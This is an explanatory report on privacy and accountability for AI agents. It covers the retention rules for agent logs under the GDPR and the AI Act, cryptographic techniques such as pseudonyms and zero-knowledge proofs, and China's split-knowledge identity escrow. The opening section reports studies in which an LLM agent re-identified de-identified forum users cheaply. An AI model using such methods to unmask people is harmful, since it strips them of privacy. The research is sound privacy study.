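### Records with the names removed

De-identified records, the middle tier, have protected privacy less well. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They had a language model summarise each user's posts, removed names, handles and links, and gave the result to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 users and named the wrong person for 25. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

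Lermen and colleagues point out that these people were easier to find than most, since anyone who links to their LinkedIn profile is probably not trying to hide. They also tested the agent on people whose identities someone had tried to protect. Anthropic had published 125 partly redacted interviews with scientists about their use of AI, and the agent tried to identify the scientists in 33 that discussed past research. It appears to have identified nine correctly and two wrongly, though these figures are less certain because the researchers had to judge the matches by hand.

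In both tests the agent used clues that a skilled investigator could also have used, but using an agent takes less effort. A company that releases a million de-identified logs can therefore no longer assume that nobody would bother to go through them.

None of these studies tested an agent's activity log. Such a log might be easier to re-identify than forum posts, since it can contain exact times, places and purchases, or harder, if it holds only a few routine tasks. Removing more detail would help, but the judge called the heavily redacted ChatGPT logs that OpenAI gave the news organisations "unusable". De-identified logs are therefore probably best treated as identifiable and given only to parties bound not to look for names.

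### What European law requires

Chan and colleagues note that an agent's log may count as personal data, for instance when the agent can open files that identify people. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) then applies. Article 5 sets no fixed retention period, but it allows an organisation to collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose (data minimisation) and to keep that data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose requires (storage limitation).

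The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires logs to be kept for systems it classes as high-risk, which include those that screen job applicants. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require the company that provides the system and the organisation that uses it to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. These rules would normally cover a hiring agent, but probably not an agent that pays a household's electricity bill.

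The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, in its Digital Omnibus package, to delay them to no later than 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. On that timetable, the six-month minimum does not yet apply to an employer that uses an AI agent for hiring.

When it does, an employer that deletes everything after 30 days will break the AI Act, and one that keeps everything for ten years in case a bias emerges will have trouble justifying it under the GDPR. Employers have many options between the two. For most high-risk systems, the Act requires logs of events that help identify risks and monitor the system, but not the full content of every interaction. An employer could keep a short record of each hiring decision under a pseudonym, store the names separately, and delete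 the text of the CVs sooner. Zero retention by the deployer could also be compatible with the Act if the employer kept the required logs itself.

This compromise doesn't remove the conflict entirely. An investigator who suspects that a hiring agent is biased may need the CVs to find out whether the rejected candidates were equally qualified. The employer would then have to justify keeping them, and might keep only a sample.

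Anonymous data falls outside the GDPR, so an organisation could keep it indefinitely. But removing names is rarely enough to make data anonymous. The test in draft guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, as Anthropic summarises them, is whether anyone could single out a person's record, link it to information held elsewhere, or infer something specific about that person. A pseudonym would often not stop someone singling out a person's record in an agent's log, because only one traveller may match a particular combination of flight, clinic and date.

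## Showing that an agent is accountable without revealing its user

### When a service need not know the user

A service often needs to know only that an agent has permission to do something. Surapani and colleagues distinguish authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorisation, which determines whether the rules allow it. An agent collecting a museum ticket could present a signed token showing that someone has paid. The museum would check that the token was genuine and unused, and would have no reason to ask who bought it.

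*IDs for AI Systems* recommends trying identifiers on a limited scale and keeping services open to agents without them, which leaves room for this. Chan and colleagues think identifiers are most warranted where an agent could have a large effect, such as when it moves money or contacts real people. They also suggest that a service could let an agent skip a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep software out, in exchange for an identifier that would help the service deter abuse.

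Even when someone must answer for an agent's actions, the service the agent uses may not need to know who that person is. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, define identity binding as verifying someone's identity and linking it to an agent or its actions. Neither step makes the identity public. Car number plates work this way, since anyone can write one down but a registry holds the owner's name. A trusted intermediary could hold the names of agents' users and release a name for legal action, as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations. Chan and colleagues leave open who could ask the intermediary for a name and on what grounds. They also think binding will not suit every use of agents, because even the threat of losing anonymity can discourage whistleblowers.

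### Revealing less to each service

Three cryptographic techniques can limit what a service learns. Suppose an agent rents a film from an online service that must check that the customer is over 18. The user has a digital credential from a bank.

| Technique | What the agent sends | What the service checks | What the service learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise pseudonym | A code that its deployer uses for this customer at this service only | The deployer's signature on the code | Whether this customer has rented before |
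| Selective disclosure | The entry "over 18" from the credential | The bank's signature, and that the bank has not cancelled the credential | The customer is over 18 and has a credential from this bank |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A proof that the birth date in the credential is at least 18 years ago | The proof, using the bank's public key | The same, even if the credential has no "over 18" entry |

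A deployer can make pairwise pseudonyms by hashing a secret key together with the customer's account number and the service's name. The same inputs always give the same code, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from the code to the customer. Only the deployer can match the codes held by different services, so it could tell when several of them were complaining about the same customer. The services could still match their records on other details, such as a delivery address.

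*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three parties in selective disclosure: the issuer, the holder and the verifier. Here they are the bank, the user and the film service. In one common design, the bank combines each fact with a random number, hashes the result, and signs the list of hashes. The agent reveals one fact and the random number paired with it, and the film service checks that they produce one of the signed hashes. The service learns nothing useful from the other hashes.

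Zero-knowledge proofs are more flexible, because the user can prove a statement that the issuer never wrote down. Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, built a system in which one agent proves to another that a client's share order is within a $10 million limit without revealing the amount. In the worked example, the order is for $7.35 million. The proof has three steps:

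1. A program next to the client's data commits to the amount, *v*, by publishing C = *v*G + *r*H. G and H are fixed public points on an elliptic curve, and *r* is a secret random number. C reveals nothing about *v*, but the program can't later pretend that it committed to a different amount.
2. The checking software calculates (limit × G) − C. This is a commitment to the limit minus *v*, and the checker can calculate it without knowing *v*.
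3. The program proves that both *v* and the limit minus *v* lie between 0 and 2³² − 1, counted in cents. If the order were too large, the subtraction would give a negative number, which this kind of arithmetic turns into an enormous positive one, and the program could not produce a valid proof.

Each proof also incorporates a one-time number and the order's reference, so an agent can't reuse it for another order.

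On one ordinary virtual processor, a proof took 6.2 milliseconds to make and 1.0 milliseconds to check, and was 608 bytes long. Gopalakrishna gives these figures for the whole comparison, but the benchmarks list the same figures for a single range check, and the comparison needs two. The true times and size could therefore be up to about twice as large, which would still be negligible for most agents. Proving that a language model ran correctly takes far longer, and Gopalakrishna cites a figure of about 15 minutes for one run of a model with 13 billion parameters.

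The proof does not show that the committed amount is the real one. A compromised program could commit to $5 million when the client's records list $12 million, and the proof would still be valid. Gopalakrishna's remedy is to run the program in a secure enclave, a protected area of a processor that can certify which software is running. The tests used a stand-in for the enclave's certificates, so they showed that the procedure worked but not that it was secure. Even a real enclave would certify only the software, and someone could still feed the program false data unless it had a protected connection to the original records.

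The system hides the amount but names both agents in each proof, so an observer who saw a burst of limit checks could guess that a client was trading heavily.

Similar proofs could reduce what auditors see. *Zero-Knowledge Audit for Internet of Agents* (Jing and Qi, 2025) proposes a system in which agents exchange messages as usual and later send proofs about them to an outside auditor. Without reading the messages, the auditor can confirm that they had the right format or, for billing, how much computation an agent used. The paper reports that checking adds a communication overhead of less than 4.14%. However, the other agent still sees the full messages, and an auditor who knows only their format could not tell whether an agent had booked the wrong patient.

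### Chains of agents

These techniques are harder to use when agents pass work to one another. An agent planning a trip might give the hotel search to a second agent, which uses a third to pay. The hotel would want proof that the third agent's authority came from a real customer and that no agent had expanded it along the way. But the customer might not want the hotel to see every agent involved, or what each one was doing.

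Otsuka and colleagues found that no deployed standard exists for passing authority down a chain of agents, even without this privacy requirement. Chan and colleagues note that today's access tokens can't link a sub-agent's activity to the agent that created it. Surapani and colleagues add that delegation can branch and merge, so there may be no single chain to prove. They also consider it an unsolved problem to limit what agents can do through combinations of many individually permitted actions.

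Gopalakrishna compares two ways of checking a chain of agents. Each agent can prove its claims to the next, which leaves a record at every step, or one combined proof can cover several claims. Combining 16 proofs reduced their total size from 10,752 bytes to 928 and roughly halved the checking time, though the combined proof took about 173 milliseconds to make. It also left a less detailed record, which would make it harder for an investigator to find the agent that went wrong. The tests combined checks on numbers and did not show that a chain of agents had stayed within a user's instructions.

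### Identity escrow in China

If an agent commits fraud, the victim or the police will probably want its user's name. Identity escrow hides a person's identity from ordinary parties but lets an authorised body recover it. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a national system in China that divides the information needed to recover an identity between two government bodies, which the paper calls split-knowledge binding.

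The paper describes its authors' own work. Yifan He, the lead author, founded and runs Red Date Technology, which helped develop the system and owns part of the joint venture that operates it. The other authors work for state bodies involved in the system. When the paper came out in July, the system was in internal testing and due to launch publicly in the third quarter of 2026. The launch is unconfirmed.

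Other Chinese schemes are easy to mistake for this one. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology began a trial of an agent identity network and opened it to applicants, according to 证券时报's *中国信通院智能体标识与身份网络面向社会开放接入* on 9 October, but the report does not connect the network to He and colleagues' system. Agents can also have identity codes under GB/Z 185, a series of seven national standards. *China unveils national AI agent standards to accelerate interoperable AI ecosystem* (Li, 2026) reports that the series covers how agents identify themselves, find one another and use tools. The standards are guidance, and more than 2,000 agents had codes by July, according to 华声在线's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026). These codes make each agent traceable, while split-knowledge binding concerns who can find out whose agent it is.

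To join He and colleagues' system, a user opens the State Information Center's app, and the app redirects them to the Ministry of Public Security's identity service. The ministry verifies their identity, partly by scanning their face, and sends the Center a confirmation and a reference number. This number is a pairwise pseudonym, so the ministry would give any other organisation a different one for the same person.

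The user goes through this check only once. For each new agent, they register the agent's public key with the Center, which issues a credential linking the key to the user's pseudonymous record. The credential contains neither the user's name nor the reference number. The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC) also gives the agent a public address that looks like an email address.

Suppose the agent then pays an electricity bill through a service that requires accountability. The agent uses the credential to make a new proof for that request, and the service checks the proof to confirm that a verified person is accountable for the agent. The service keeps the proof in case of a dispute but does not learn who the person is.

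If the payment turns out to be fraudulent, the proof shows which agent made it. A legal authority can order the State Information Center to hand over the reference number for that agent, and then order the ministry to match the number to a name.

| Who | What they hold | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | Names and reference numbers | Any record of the agents |
| State Information Center | Reference numbers, agents' keys and addresses | Names |
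| CNNIC | Agents' addresses and public keys | Names and reference numbers |
| The service | Proofs from each agent that used it | Names and reference numbers |
| Legal authority, after a trace | The agent and the user's name | |

A thief who stole either government database would have only half of what they needed to identify a user, and a service would have no name from this system to sell or give to a court. This improves on a single table of users. However, the design assumes that people run agents on their own devices or cloud accounts, and it would hide little from a deployer.

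### Where the split fails

He and colleagues concede that a state with power over both bodies can identify anyone in the system. The law is supposed to limit traces, but no technical control would block an improper trace, or bulk tracing if the law allowed it. The split between the two bodies may be even weaker in police investigations. Law-enforcement authorities are among those who may trace an agent, and the Ministry of Public Security runs China's police, so the order to the ministry could come from within it.

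Services can still match their records of an agent, because it uses the same public address everywhere. They can't use the reference number to do this, because they never see it. An agent that books one household's appointments could also reveal its user through its actions alone, as He and colleagues accept. The State Information Center can see which agents share a reference number, so it could combine one person's agents into a single profile.

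Users do not find out when someone traces them. He and colleagues argue that only the legal authority could tell users, since each government body sees only its own step. But the ministry looks up the name, so it could apparently tell the user about the request.

No single body can audit a whole trace either. The Center can record which agent's reference number it released, and the ministry can record which number it matched to a name, but anyone who combined the two logs could link the agent to the name. He and colleagues suggest giving an independent body the power to compare the logs under strict rules. Until that happens, their claim that the split makes abuse more visible is only partly convincing, because the evidence would exist but nobody would be able to see the pattern.

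A trace can also lead to the wrong person. A fraudster could pay a stranger to pass the face check once and then link any number of agents to that stranger. He et al. expect a black market in verified identities, as has happened with other real-name systems.

### Threshold cryptography and user-held credentials

Threshold cryptography would make improper traces technically harder. The system could encrypt each user's identity so that recovering it required, for example, any three of five key holders to cooperate. He and colleagues admit that this would resist abuse better than their own design, but say it would have meant rebuilding the ministry's national identity service. It would also require institutions across the country to manage keys, and a legitimate trace could fail if too few key holders were available.

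Another objection is that the state would probably appoint the key holders anyway. This is a serious problem where one government controls all the likely candidates, but less so in a country whose courts and regulators regularly refuse the government's requests.

User-held credentials, such as those in the European Digital Identity Wallet, let people decide what to reveal. He and colleagues object that a user could refuse to reveal anything after an agent had caused harm. They also think choosing what to disclose in each transaction may be impractical when an agent makes thousands of decisions, though users could avoid much of that work by setting rules in advance.

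He and colleagues point out that the wallet's credential formats show the same issuer signature each time someone presents a given credential. An issuer that obtained a service's records could recognise the signature and work out where the user had presented the credential. EU law forbids issuers from tracking people this way without their authorisation, but the technology does not prevent it.

He and colleagues favour escrow if the main threat to users comes from companies, and user-held credentials if it comes from the state. They advise against escrow if courts can't restrain the authority that carries out traces, but decline to judge whether courts in China can. The whole case for their system depends on the answer, so although the paper shows that such a system can be built, it gives little reason to think that people in China would be safe using it.

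### The dispute over anonymous agents

According to He and colleagues, companies that sell identity systems for agents, such as Okta and Ping Identity, treat "no anonymous agents" as a basic rule. Their products register every agent, tie it to a verified person or organisation, and let the operator audit what it does. Lin and colleagues also want to tie every agent to a liable person, because AI systems have no legal standing of their own and the law attributes an agent's actions to whoever it acts for.

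Lin and colleagues do not think accountability requires publishing the user's name, and their design uses selective disclosure to keep it private. But the design also records on a public blockchain which agents belong to which pseudonymous user. Anyone could look up all of a user's agents, so identifying the owner of one would reveal who owns the others.

He and colleagues agree that someone must be traceable. Otherwise, they argue, one can "watch an anonymous actor in perfect detail and still have no defendant". A log might show exactly how an agent carried out a scam, and the agent's bad reputation might keep other people away, but the victim would still have nobody to sue.

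This is a good argument for having a defendant, but the defendant need not always be the user. Chan and colleagues mention in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that an insurer could take responsibility for some of an agent's actions. If an agent booked the wrong museum ticket, a refund from an insurer or the deployer would probably be enough. A refund would not be enough for deliberate fraud, because the fraudster could start another agent.

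Escrow does not make it easy for victims to sue either, because they can't find out who harmed them unless an authority agrees to start a trace. Someone who had lost only £40 might struggle to get one. Services can't ban the person responsible, so they can return with a new agent. The State Information Center can block all of a person's agents without naming the person, but only if an authorised government agency formally requests it. He and colleagues have not settled which agencies qualify or how a blocked user could appeal.

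Critics of any tracing channel argue that governments will find new uses for it, so a power meant for serious crime could spread to minor offences, civil disputes or routine surveillance. He and colleagues take this seriously, and cite security researchers' long-standing case against giving governments special access to encrypted communications. They respond to one part of that case by noting that their system has no single database to steal. They concede that they have no technical answer to the argument that building such a channel makes it seem normal and harder to remove.

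Joining the system is voluntary under current Chinese law, but people may have little choice if banks and shops start to require it. He and colleagues recommend independent oversight, regular reviews with expiry dates for tracing powers, and published statistics on traces. They plan to report how often authorities use the tracing mechanism after launch, though government secrecy rules may prevent them from giving exact figures, or any figures. They warn that a low number would be hard to interpret, since it could mean that tracing deters misuse or that few people have joined.
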